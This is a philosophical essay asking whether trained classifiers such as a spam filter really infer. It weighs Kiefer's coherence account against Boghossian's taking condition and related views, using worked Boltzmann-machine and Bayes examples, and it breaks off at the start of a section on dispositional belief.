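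### Harman's account of inference

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, first says what inference is without mentioning perception, then argues that certain neural networks, which their designers offered as models of perception, perform inference in this sense. He doesn't think inference requires awareness, because people sometimes wake from a nap with the solution to a problem, and the obvious explanation is that they were reasoning while they slept.

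His account of inference comes from Gilbert Harman's 1973 book *Thought*. Suppose Tom believes that Ruth is in her office, and that whenever she is there her light is on. He looks up and sees a dark window. His two beliefs imply that the light is on, but instead of drawing that conclusion, he will give up one of them. Which one he gives up depends on what else he believes, for example that the bulb was flickering yesterday. Describing this as a chain of small deductions, in which Tom first infers that the light is on and then rejects a premise because he can see that it isn't, has two problems. He would believe for a moment that the light was both on and off, and the chain would give him no reason to drop one premise rather than the other.

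Harman concluded that inference starts from everything a person believes and ends with a new total view, rather than going from a few premises to one conclusion. The person tries to make the view more coherent, meaning more complete, more plausible and less ad hoc, while changing as little as possible. Kiefer takes a fuller definition of coherence from Laurence BonJour. On this definition, a set of beliefs is coherent if it is largely consistent and its members support one another in many ways, so a set of unrelated truths is consistent but not coherent.

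Harman's account also deals with a puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believed everything that probable would believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. On Harman's account, nobody can infer that a particular ticket will lose, because a view in which ticket 17 wins is just as coherent as one in which ticket 18 wins.

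Kiefer extends the account to degrees of belief, so that raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.83 is a change of view even though no belief is gained or lost. He also extends it to suppositions, since people can reason from premises they don't accept. He considers a transition between representations rational if it tends to give true outputs for true inputs, and would do so in other circumstances too. Deduction always does this, and induction usually does in a world like ours. He applies the idea to probabilities by treating them as frequencies across sets of situations, so an output of 0.83 can be right or wrong depending on how often such messages are spam.

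According to Kiefer, this is enough for inference. He requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion only in the weak sense of being disposed to move from one to the other. He also doesn't require representations to be built like sentences. A picture could consist of thousands of representations, each marking the brightness of one point and each true or false. But he accepts that perception isn't inference if its inputs cannot be true or false.

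Kiefer's claim that, with large collections of representations, preserving truth amounts to maximising coherence needs more support than he gives it. A paranoid person's beliefs can be consistent, closely connected and mostly false. Coherence leads towards truth only if observations carry enough weight to break up such a system. Kiefer supposes that incoming signals are generally stronger and steadier than signals arising inside the network. That would help, but it is a claim about particular networks and doesn't follow from the idea of coherence.

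### A network that settles

His main example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983, an early form of the Boltzmann machine. Every unit is either on or off, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. Outside input fixes some of the units. Each of the others repeatedly adds up the weights of its connections to units that are on and subtracts a threshold. The sigmoid function converts the result into the probability that the unit will be on. Each unit stands for a proposition, which the network treats as true while the unit is on.

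A machine could have one unit fixed on, for "the street is wet", and two free units, for "it rained" and "a street cleaner came by". Each hypothesis has a connection of weight 3 to the wet street. A weight of −3 connects the two hypotheses, because either would make the other unnecessary. The threshold is 1 for rain and 2 for the street cleaner, which is rarer. If both free units are off at first, the sum for rain is 3 − 1 = 2, so the rain unit comes on with probability 0.88. If it does, the sum for the street cleaner is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, so that unit comes on with probability only 0.12. As the updates continue, the share of time the machine spends in each combination gradually stops changing.

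Each combination's share is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its energy, so the machine spends most of its time in low-energy combinations. A combination's energy is the sum of the thresholds of the free units that are on, minus the sum of the weights of all connections between units that are on. We can now add a third fixed unit for "there is a cleaning truck round the corner", with a connection of weight 3 to the street cleaner unit and none to the rain unit.

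| Combination | Energy, no truck | Share of time | Energy, truck seen | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 8.3% | 0 | 1.2% |
| Rain only | −2 | 61.0% | −2 | 8.9% |
| Street cleaner only | −1 | 22.5% | −4 | 65.7% |
| Both | 0 | 8.3% | −3 | 24.2% |

The probability of rain is 0.69 without the truck and 0.33 with it, although the truck has no connection to rain. The new evidence makes the street cleaner more likely, which leaves less for rain to explain. This is the kind of change Harman had in mind, in which one observation alters a whole view.

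Kiefer links the formula for a single update to Bayes' theorem. The spam filter's sigmoid unit uses the same formula, in which the threshold represents the log prior odds and the weights represent log likelihood ratios. The match is imperfect in two ways. The weights are the same in both directions, whereas the theorem treats evidence and hypothesis differently, and the design has to account for absent evidence, as the spam filter's bias does. Hinton and Sejnowski knew of both problems, and Kiefer thinks they can be overcome.

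Energy provides the link to Harman. Hinton and Sejnowski interpret the energy of a combination as how far it fails to fit the input and breaks the constraints between hypotheses. In the example, "both" has a higher energy than "rain only" because it includes an unnecessary explanation. Energy therefore measures incoherence, and the machine tends to reduce this incoherence as it settles. Training adjusts the weights until the machine produces roughly the same patterns when it runs without input as when real input holds some of its units fixed. The machine then has a generative model, which is a model of how its inputs come about.

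Harman's other principle, changing as little as possible, is easier to see in a model that the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2005. In this model, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. The network weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If the network estimates a distance at 20 metres with a precision of 1, and new evidence indicates 26 metres with a precision of 2, the combined estimate is (20 × 1 + 26 × 2) / 3 = 24 metres. A more precise old estimate would have moved less. On Kiefer's reading, precision sets the balance between conserving the old view and fitting it to the evidence.

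These networks do match Harman's account, but only if their units stand for propositions. A piece of magnetic material also settles into low-energy arrangements, and simple models of it use the same equations as the Boltzmann machine, but nobody thinks the magnet is inferring anything. Kiefer concedes that his account of inference is only as demanding as the account of representation that goes with it.

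### Answering in one pass

Settling is slow, and most classifiers don't do it. They have more in common with the Helmholtz machine, which Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal described in 1995. Its layers of units are connected by generative weights, which run down from causes to inputs, and separate recognition weights, which run up from inputs to causes. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the recognition weights produce causes for a real input, and the generative weights are adjusted to reproduce the input from those causes. In the other, the generative weights generate causes and then an input from them, and the recognition weights are adjusted to recover the causes. After training, the machine computes causes for a new input in a single upward pass.

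This fast inference loses accuracy because, in the original design, the units in a layer come on independently of one another once the layer below is fixed. Suppose such a machine is given the wet street and has learned the right probability for each hypothesis, 0.69 for rain and 0.31 for the street cleaner. It will still get the combinations wrong, producing both hypotheses together 21% of the time and neither 21% of the time, instead of 8% each.

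Kiefer acknowledges that the machine arguably doesn't carry out coherence-maximising inference in Harman's sense, since nothing flows from the top down while it interprets an input. He points out that training makes its interpretations more coherent overall. But that means the search for coherence happens during training, and the upward pass only uses the results.

Computer scientists call this arrangement amortised inference, after the accounting practice of spreading a machine's price over its years of use. Calculating a posterior from a generative model can take a great deal of computation. Twenty yes-or-no hypotheses have 1,048,576 combinations, and *Complex Probabilistic Inference* (Gershman and Beck, 2017) describes the problems facing high-level cognition as "intractably complex". A system can do most of the computation once, in training. It draws a hypothesis from the prior, uses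 the generative model to produce evidence for it, and trains a second network to recover the hypothesis from the evidence. With log loss, the average loss is lowest when that network's output equals the posterior, for the same reason as with the spam filter. After training, the network needs one forward pass to process each new piece of evidence.

We can build the spam filter in this way, using the three percentages that the Bayes program stores as the generative model. If we generate a million messages from them and train a sigmoid unit on those messages, it will end up with almost the same weight and bias as the unit trained on real mail. If the unit trained on generated messages infers because of what happens in its forward pass, so does the unit trained on real mail, because the same thing happens in both.

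That is the best argument for extending the claim to ordinary classifiers, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who has memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 gives the product without multiplying. Perhaps both units are like that, and "amortised inference" names a way of avoiding inference at the moment of use. Which view is right depends on what Kiefer's argument requires and whether a forward pass meets those requirements.

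A well-calibrated spam filter tends to preserve truth. Given a correct record of whether "prize" occurs in a message, it produces a correct probability of spam, and it would do so for other messages too. But it doesn't search for coherence. It corresponds to a Boltzmann machine with only one free unit, which reaches the right probability in a single update because there is no other hypothesis that could support or conflict with it. A deeper classifier has many units, but activity flows through them in one direction, so a later layer cannot correct an earlier one during the pass. The filter also uses only one word, whereas Harman's reasoner draws on everything they believe.

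The filter also has no model of how its inputs arise. About one message in ten in its mailbox contains "prize". A different mailbox could have the word in half its messages, with the same share of spam as the first among messages with the word and among messages without it. The best weight and bias depend only on those two shares, so they would be the same for both mailboxes. Since the filter's two numbers fit either mailbox, they can't be a model of the mail. Language models are an exception among classifiers, because the labels they predict are the next pieces of their own input. A language model trained only to predict text is a generative model of text, though it may not model what the text is about.

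Near the end of the paper, Kiefer suggests that simple feedforward systems, meaning networks without loops, may not represent anything under his preferred account of representation, and so may not genuinely infer. His argument is therefore good support for the claim that a Boltzmann machine infers, but much weaker support for the claim that a spam filter does.

### Defining inference by appraisal

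Susanna Siegel gives another argument, which doesn't depend on a search for coherence. In her 2017 book *The Rationality of Perception*, she describes Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. Siegel argues that the fault lies in the experience as well as in what Jill does with it. In her view, an experience can inherit the faults of the belief behind it, as a conclusion inherits the faults of its premises, because experiences can themselves result from inference.

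For Siegel, to infer is to respond to information in a distinctive way, and a person can do this without being able to say which information they responded to. Someone queuing at a post office may come to think that the clerk is kind because of her tone of voice, her face and the way she handles parcels, without being able to identify any of these as the reason. A classifier that combines hundreds of cues is in a similar position. But Siegel's cases all involve a person, who could be reasonable or unreasonable in forming the view, and it is not obvious how much of her account still applies when no person is involved.

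In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo draw on Siegel's work but drop its restriction to people. They define inference as a rationally evaluable transition from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information relevant to an organism. It requires no consciousness, language or formal rules. They say that parts of a mind, non-human organisms and "potentially certain artificial systems" could infer. In their chapter (Colombo and Laukaityte, 2025), they complain that many philosophers over-intellectualise inference and so lose touch with successful scientific practice.

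Scientific practice is a weaker guide here than they suggest. When a psychologist says that the visual system infers an object's distance, the word "infers" suggests which information the system uses and which errors to expect. But an engineer who speaks of run-time inference in a formula for house prices means only that the formula is running. An account that respects every scientific use would have to cover both uses.

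Laukaityte and Colombo's mention of organisms matters more, because they judge the rationality of a transition by how well it serves the creature making the inference, given its needs and goals. They count speed and economy as well as accuracy. Taken strictly, their definition includes a bacterium moving towards food more easily than a spam filter, which has nothing to gain unless we count its users' goals.

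### Whether the account leaves room for bad inference

People infer badly in predictable ways, but defining an inference as a transition that tends to preserve truth seems to rule out bad inference. For example, someone who knows how often "prize" occurs in spam and in other mail, but forgets that only a fifth of mail is spam, will put the probability that a message containing "prize" is spam at 0.95 instead of 0.83. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

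One of Kiefer's replies is that people carry shortcuts that work well in one setting into another where they fail. He prefers the reply that they reason correctly about the wrong problem. Bayes' theorem does give 0.95 if half of all mail is spam, so the person's mistake is in how they represent the situation. He treats logical fallacies similarly. "If it rained, the streets are wet; they are wet; so it rained" is invalid as a deduction, but it is a sensible guess at the best explanation if no other comes to mind.

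This is plausible for base-rate neglect, but it excuses too much. Suppose an engineer's mistake leaves a filter with an output of 0.13 when "prize" occurs and 0.83 when it doesn't. These outputs are badly wrong for this mailbox, but they would be exactly right for some other possible mailbox, as would any pair of outputs between 0 and 1. If we can always say that a system has misrepresented its problem, then no filter ever reasons badly, and requiring a tendency to preserve truth no longer rules anything out.

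Kiefer could require independent evidence of the misrepresentation. In a program that stores the prior separately and applies Bayes' theorem, we might find a prior of 0.5 where it should be 0.2. The trained unit has no separate prior to check, because its bias combines the prior with the effect of the word's absence. So the reply can work for systems that store their premises separately, but not for classifiers like this one, where it is most needed.

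The objection doesn't apply to Siegel, or to Laukaityte and Colombo, because they require only that a transition be open to rational appraisal, and a transition that fails the appraisal is still open to it. But they have to say where the standard of appraisal comes from. A filter trained with absolute error gives nearly 1 for every message with "prize". That output is overconfident as a probability, but it sorts mail into two folders with no more mistakes than 0.83 would. The engineer's purpose determines which standard applies, and nothing in the weights does. A builder's purpose sets the standard for a sieve in the same way, and a sieve doesn't reason, so having such a standard doesn't show that the filter reasons.

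### Inference and association

Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell because they had learned an association, a link that forms when two things repeatedly occur together. Their response is the usual example of a mental transition that isn't an inference. A weight that training has adjusted on thousands of messages looks like such a link. The worry that what seems to be inference is only association is older than neural networks. According to Hatfield, George Berkeley rejected the idea that we judge distances, and explained our perception of them by association. Helmholtz kept the word "inference" but explained inference as a kind of association.

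The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has tried to distinguish inference from association by structure. On his view, a thinker who infers moves from one thought to another because a mental rule applies to the form of those thoughts, not because past learning has linked them. Kiefer answers that this may suit deduction but not induction. No rule about form leads from "it's raining" to "the streets are wet". Support for the conclusion comes from how often streets are wet when it rains, and the strength of a learned association depends on that same frequency.

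Mandelbaum also holds that associations run equally in both directions, so that salt brings pepper to mind as readily as pepper brings salt. Kiefer replies that connections between neurons don't generally work like that, because a connection strengthens when the first neuron fires just before the second, but not when the second fires just before the first. The filter isn't symmetrical either. Given the word "prize", it computes a 0.83 probability of spam, but it can't compute the probability of "prize" given spam, which is 0.40.

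These replies show that neither form nor symmetry separates induction from association, but something else might. Suppose a woman has learned from a folder of old mail that "prize" is a sign of spam. When a colleague tells her that somebody made the messages up as a joke, she gives up the conclusion at once. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell stops expecting it only after hearing the bell many times without being fed. Kiefer accepts that these kinds of change clearly differ, although he thinks both are rational in the same sense. The spam filter changes as the dog does, because people can give it more mail but can't give it a reason.

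Laukaityte and Colombo reject the sharp division and propose a continuum from mere causation to conscious reasoning in language. This seems to describe the cases correctly, and we can place a language model, whose output can change at once when someone adds a sentence to its input, further along it than a spam filter. But the continuum leaves open where inference begins. In a comment on their summary, Paul Bello doubted that deliberate reasoning belongs on the continuum, since it seems to depend on capacities that some creatures have and others lack.

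### Whether there are representations to infer from

All these accounts assume that the states at both ends of the transition represent something. Nico Orlandi denies this for the early stages of vision. In Orlandi's view, a cell that responds to edges is a detector. It reacts to its immediate cause, the light on the retina, and does not model anything distant or absent. Such states may lead the visual system to behave as a rational reasoner would, but they aren't premises. The system doesn't infer anything from them, just as a thermostat doesn't infer from the bending of its metal strip that the room is cold.

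Kiefer replies that Orlandi looks for representations in the wrong place. A dot on a map represents Leipzig only because of its position relative to the other dots. In the same way, a unit can represent something because its place in the network corresponds to that thing's place in the world, even if the unit on its own is only a detector. Such a network can also represent what is absent, as people do when they dream or imagine. Kiefer admits that he hasn't fully defended this view.

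This is a good start on an answer for the Boltzmann and Helmholtz machines, which can run without input and produce patterns like those the world would have produced. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because its activity begins with an input and ends with a label. The spam filter has only two numbers, so it has hardly any structure that could correspond to anything. A large image classifier has a great deal of structure, and experiments can test whether it matches relations among the things in the images.

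Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe make a similar demand of anyone who believes in inferences below the level of the person. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Inference and Consciousness*, they insist that the states involved must be representations and not merely carry information, as tree rings do about a tree's age. They doubt anyone has shown this, and conclude that talk of such inferences is at best a stopgap until we have a theory that doesn't need it. We already have that theory for the spam filter, since the weight, the bias and the sigmoid function account for every output.

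## The case that inferring requires taking premises as support

For Kiefer, inferring requires only a disposition to go from certain premises to certain conclusions. Many philosophers reply that someone who infers must also regard the premises as a reason for the conclusion, and that this separates inferring from merely having one thought after another. It is hard to see how a spam filter could regard anything as a reason.

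### What a causal link leaves out

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with a person who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet. Having these thoughts in this order isn't enough for inference, even if the earlier ones cause the last. In an example Boghossian takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first.

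The coffee example might fail to be inference only because its causal route is roundabout, so Boghossian adds one with a direct link. A depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" always leads straight to "yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he isn't treating his fun as evidence of suffering. According to Boghossian, he doesn't meet the taking condition, which requires anyone who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw it for that reason. Boghossian adapted the condition from the logician Gottlob Frege, whose wording implied that the premises really do justify the conclusion, so that nobody could infer badly. Boghossian requires only that the person takes the premises to justify it.

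The condition is based on the idea that reasoning is something people do, with the aim of finding out what their beliefs support. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) compares reasoning with digestion. Both can go well or badly, but we hold people responsible for how they reason and only indirectly for how they digest.

The condition also explains why a mathematician worries when told that her premises could be true and her conclusion false, while a scientist need not. This is because the mathematician took her premises to guarantee the conclusion, while the scientist took his only to make it likely. The condition explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, too. The axioms support the theorem, but an ordinary person can't see this without the proof. This example is awkward for Kiefer, because a system that jumped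 from the axioms to the theorem would preserve truth perfectly.

### Carroll's regress

Children seem able to infer without a further belief that their premises support their conclusion. This is a problem for the obvious way to understand taking, which is as such a belief. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and reasons that his friend would not have left it where he was hiding, so his friend must be somewhere else. The boy may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another.

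A deeper difficulty comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, reconstructs it step by step, and his reconstruction works equally well for the wet streets:

- A: It rained last night.
- B: If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
- Z: The streets are wet.

To infer Z from A and B, the woman must take A and B to support Z. Call this belief C. If C is one more premise, she is now inferring Z from A, B and C, so she must take those three to support Z. That belief, D, is a fourth premise, and she then needs a belief, E, that all four support Z. However many beliefs she adds, she still needs another before she can draw the conclusion.

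The same problem arises in programming. A file containing A and B produces no conclusion until a program runs that derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Adding C to the file doesn't help, because something other than a line in the file has to operate on the lines.

Boghossian objects to the suggestion that C is a background belief and not a premise. A conclusion rests on its premises but not on background beliefs, he argues, so the distinction relies on the very notion a theory of inference has to explain, that of a conclusion resting on a belief.

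### Citing reasons and following rules

On another reading of "taking", the woman takes A and B to support Z if she would cite them when asked why she believes Z. This requires no extra state at the time of the inference. Boghossian answers that her citing them would be good evidence that they are her reasons but can't make them her reasons, because they must already have helped cause her belief. Similarly, an engineer could make any spam filter, even the two-row table, print "because the message contains 'prize'" next to its output without changing how the filter arrived at 0.83.

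Boghossian finds it more promising to say that the woman follows the rule that from "p" and "if p then q" one may conclude "q". A rule is general, which fits how people reason. For example, if we are told that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that x is such a space-time, most of us can confidently conclude that x has no Cauchy surface, even with little idea of what either term means.

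John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), also defends a rule-following account. He holds that a reasoner says the contents of the premises to herself and applies a rule to them to construct the conclusion. He contrasts this with a "jogging" model, on which she only rehearses the premises and an automatic process produces the conclusion. Boghossian agrees with Broome that the reasoner is active right up to the conclusion, but doubts that people must say their premises to themselves.

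But following a rule seems to require inference. Someone with the rule "answer every e-mail at once" has to notice that an e-mail has arrived and conclude that the rule now requires an answer. If all inferring is rule-following and all rule-following includes inferring, then each inference requires another one first, and nobody can begin. We could avoid this by defining rule-following as a disposition to conform to the rule, but then the rule no longer explains the disposition. In 2012 Boghossian concluded that rule-following has no analysis, and that reasoning might be as hard as consciousness to fit into a scientific picture of the world.

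By 2018 Boghossian thought the regress could be stopped. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left doesn't have to infer, when it does, that she should now play one. Her general intention guides her arm directly. And people take simple premises to support a conclusion because they have a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so they don't need an earlier inference to take them that way. The tennis example is good, but it also helps Boghossian's opponents. If a general state can guide behaviour without any inference from it, some transitions are rational although nobody checks them, and inference might be one of those.

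### Dropping the condition, or reversing the order

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues for that conclusion with a dilemma. Suppose a state in the thinker registers that the premises support the conclusion. If its content is general (all transitions of a certain kind are in order), she must infer that this transition is of that kind. If its content is specific to this transition, she needs a different state for each of endlessly many possible inferences, and apparently she could get those states only by inferring them from something general. She can avoid both problems only if a state can control a transition without her having to work out what the state implies. But Wright says that anyone who allows unchecked transitions there has no reason to forbid them in inference itself.

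Wright's "Simple Proposal" is that someone infers a conclusion if her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. When a woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen, her desire and belief fully explain why, without a further belief that they are good reasons for going. Wright admits that he can't say what it is to do something for a reason, and that his proposal has trouble with people who regularly commit a fallacy. If nothing checks their transitions, and the transitions are also invalid, it is unclear what makes them inferences.

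Blake-Turner agrees that inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, but denies that the taking comes first. A prior taking state would be just another cause, and someone could have it and still reach the conclusion by a fluke. He argues that by drawing the conclusion, a person takes the premises to support it and commits herself to the claim that they do. He compares this to a nod that counts as a promise to deliver a message, where the nod creates the obligation. Someone who concludes that pancakes are delectable because Hagrid likes them can therefore be criticized for relying on Hagrid's bad taste, even by people who love pancakes.

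This stops the regress, because the taking needs no earlier inference to produce it. But Blake-Turner leaves open whether anyone can specify, without relying on the idea of inference, which transitions commit a person. That matters little when we know we are dealing with a person, but it leaves us without a test for whether a machine is inferring.

### Bare and rich transitions

*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) gives a more testable account, meant to let psychologists study inference whether or not it is conscious. A "bare inferential transition" is a move between language-like representations that follows a rule built into the system's architecture. The system doesn't represent this rule, but is built so that, unless something interferes, a representation of one form leads to a representation of another. This avoids Carroll's regress because the rule is never added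 as a premise.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a representation "language-like" if there is a correct way to divide it into parts. "Bananas are often yellow" has parts such as "bananas" and "yellow", but "nas a" is not one of them. A photograph of a banana can be cut anywhere, since each piece shows part of the scene. An inferential rule applies to how the parts are arranged, whatever they are about. A system infers if it goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" because of such a rule, and the same rule would apply to a green car. A system that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a fixed routine does not infer, because the routine works for only one subject.

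A transition is "rich" if the person would also endorse it, by thinking "this, therefore that", and "bare" if they would not. A logician might accept a theory on which going from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" is invalid. She may still make such transitions automatically, but hers are bare because she would not endorse them. Most people would endorse these transitions, so theirs are rich.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence of unconscious inference. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice it, and found that this made q easier to process. Flashing q instead didn't make p easier to process. An unconscious deduction would explain the difference, but so would an association running only from p to q. Mandelbaum thinks that associations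 run in both directions, but Kiefer disputes this, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### The two classifiers

We can test the spam filter and a deep image classifier. The image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, processes it in dozens of layers and assigns a probability to each of perhaps a thousand labels. Units in the early layers typically respond to edges, and those in later layers to textures and parts of objects, such as ears or wheels.

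If taking is a belief about support, the best candidate in the filter is the weight of 3.49, which measures how strongly "prize" counts in favour of spam and helps to produce the output. But the filter can only multiply by this weight. It can't compare the weight with other information or withhold the output because the weight is doubtful. Similarly, the stiffness of a kitchen scale's spring determines how far a bag of flour moves the needle, but we don't say that the scale takes anything to support anything. The image classifier has millions of such numbers, but its labels are all about what is in photographs, not whether ears are good evidence of a dog.

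Neither classifier cites reasons, and a program added to cite them would face Boghossian's objection. Both classifiers conform to rules, but nothing in either corresponds to accepting a rule and being guided by it. Boghossian instead excludes machines because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible, not the machines. This describes our practice but doesn't justify it. His better reason is that someone who infers could have done otherwise if she had thought it desirable. Neither classifier finds anything desirable, so neither meets this condition.

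Wright's proposal looks easier to satisfy because it requires no taking, but it still requires the filter to accept that "prize" occurs and, for that reason, to accept that the message is probably spam. Wright thinks that nobody can have beliefs and desires without mostly acting in the ways those beliefs and desires make rational. The filter uses its input of 1 in only one multiplication, so there is hardly any pattern of behaviour that could make that input an acceptance that "prize" occurs. The image classifier's activations have more uses, but all of them lead to the same thousand labels.

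Blake-Turner's account doesn't fit a trained classifier because a commitment has to last beyond the moment someone makes it, or nobody could hold them to it. A forward pass leaves the weights unchanged, and the next input overwrites the activations. A surrounding program may save the label, but not a commitment to the evidence for it.

Both classifiers also fail to make bare inferential transitions. The filter's input is a single 1 or 0, with no parts to arrange. The image classifier's input has parts, but only those of a picture, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that early perceptual systems follow rules without inferring. By their test, the filter's link is an association, because it can be weakened by presenting one item without the other. Retraining on legitimate newsletters that contain "prize" does this, lowering the weight from 3.49 to 1.79. Rich inferential transitions also require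 endorsement, so the classifiers are even further from making those.

The Bayes program comes closer to meeting Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions than the filter does, although the two produce the same outputs. Suppose a programmer stored its percentages as structured expressions, such as "the probability of 'prize' given spam is 0.40", and wrote instructions that applied Bayes' theorem to any expressions of that form. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect that people's probabilistic reasoning works similarly, with probabilities attached to sentence-like thoughts. On their view, then, whether a system infers depends on the procedure it uses, not the function it computes. They also assume that human thoughts have a sentence-like structure. If they are wrong about that, their conditions exclude people as well as image classifiers.

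### Whether the weights hold a premise, a rule or neither

In the Bayes program, it is natural to call the three percentages premises and the theorem a rule. The program reads the percentages from memory, and the same instructions would work with other percentages. The trained unit also reads its weight, 3.49, from memory, but whether the weight is a premise shouldn't depend on that. An engineer could write 3.49 into the formula itself, or build the unit as a circuit whose resistance does the multiplying. Nothing would then read the weight, but the filter would do the same multiplication and produce the same output.

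If the filter's weight for "prize" is a rule, it is a very narrow one: when "prize" occurs, raise the log odds of spam by 3.49. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations tied to particular contents from those that apply to any content. The filter's link from "prize" to spam is content-specific, since the weight is useless for any other word or conclusion. Going from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" works for any content, as does storing an item in memory and fetching it later. Shea describes a basic deep network as a large set of trained, content-specific dispositions to go from inputs to outputs.

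Many image classifiers apply the same small group of weights at every position in a photograph, so a network that detects a corner at the top left can also detect one at the bottom right. This makes them general across positions, but those weights still detect only corners. A language model is harder to classify. Its input consists of sentences, which have the right kind of parts, but its activations may not preserve that structure, and only experiments can show whether it applies the same transition to unfamiliar contents.

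Shea holds that human conceptual reasoning combines content-specific and non-content-specific computation, so a transition can be content-specific and still be part of reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that going from "it's red" to "it's coloured" is an inference only if the person also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise it is an association, and they predict that it would weaken if she repeatedly met one idea without the other. Psychologists could test that prediction in people.

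The weight might also be neither a premise nor a rule that the system represents. In *The Structure of Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that people can have a social bias that they nowhere represent. It is a bias because they go from beliefs about a person's social group to beliefs about that person as if they accepted a stereotype. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Johnson draws a parallel with machine learning programs, which can pick up such patterns from their data even though no programmer put them in.

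A filter with no weights shows how this is possible. It stores the 1,000 labelled messages, finds the 96 that contain "prize", as a new message does, and outputs the share of them that are spam, 0.83. It treats "prize" as a sign of spam, but no line of its code or stored item represents that link. If it stored past job applications instead, it could disadvantage a group of applicants in the same way. The trained unit is an intermediate case, because it has a number for the link but nothing that uses the number as information about the link.

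Carroll's regress showed that some connection between premises and conclusion must go unrepresented, so the lack of a representation can't be what disqualifies the filter from inferring. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the filter doesn't infer because its connection isn't logical. On Boghossian's, it doesn't infer because no agent in the filter is trying to find out what the evidence supports.

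### Animals and unreflective people

Conditions strict enough to exclude the filter may also exclude cases that should count as inference. Wright notes that a child or a smart dog can act for reasons without the concept of a reason. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also reject Boghossian's requirement. Smithies argues that the requirement can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

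Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, bases the case that animals infer on experiments that Josep Call ran with great apes. Call showed an ape two empty cups, hid them behind a screen, and put food in one of them. The ape saw the food go behind the screen but not which cup it went into. Call then removed the screen and showed that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other, as if they had reasoned "one or the other; not this one; so that one". They might have been updating a mental picture rather than using logic, but Melis argues that even then they responded to evidence much as people do.

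Boghossian answers that "inference" covers several different things. The kind that matters for judging people's rationality is an action for which they are responsible, and he doubts that animals have the necessary control. He includes quick human inferences because he thinks people tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion, much as an experienced user tacitly grasps how to unlock a phone. He sees a sign of this in how naturally people put "so" before the conclusion. He includes children because they soon understand "so" and we tell them not to jump to conclusions.

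This answer preserves the condition but makes it hard to test. If tacit taking explains how a boy who has never thought about evidence can infer, we need a reason to deny that an ape solving a similar problem also tacitly takes its premises as support. We scold children and not apes, but that might only be because children understand us.

Melis proposes a less demanding kind of taking, which involves no attitude to a proposition about support. From the outside, it consists of dispositions that keep a thinker's view of the world accurate and coherent. A fan who hates Real Madrid and would conclude from almost anything that they had lost lacks these dispositions. From the inside, taking may be a feeling that a step is right or wrong. Melis's model is a set of experiments in which people and animals sorted dot patterns into dense and sparse, earning a reward for a correct answer and a time-out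 for a mistake. When the experimenters added a symbol for skipping a trial, people and animals chose it mainly in borderline cases, which a feeling of uncertainty would explain.

A classifier partly meets the outward standard. Unlike the fan, the spam filter changes its output when the evidence changes. Its output drops from 0.83 to 0.13 if it turns out that the message didn't contain "prize". But once training is over, it would keep treating "prize" as a sign of spam even if every message with the word were innocent. An engineer could also reproduce the skipping by making a classifier skip any pattern for which neither label reaches a probability of 0.7. But the engineer would have chosen that threshold, and a probability of 0.5 concerns the pattern, not the quality of the step from the pattern to the label. Skipping alone therefore can't show whether a system senses that its own step was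 poor.

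## The case that belief is a pattern of dispositions

A spam filter that infers nothing might still believe something, since people hold many beliefs that they never inferred. Some philosophers also set conditions for belief that don't include premises, rules or steps. On their view, believing that the streets are wet means being disposed to act, react and reason as if they were. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water.

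### Acting as if it were so

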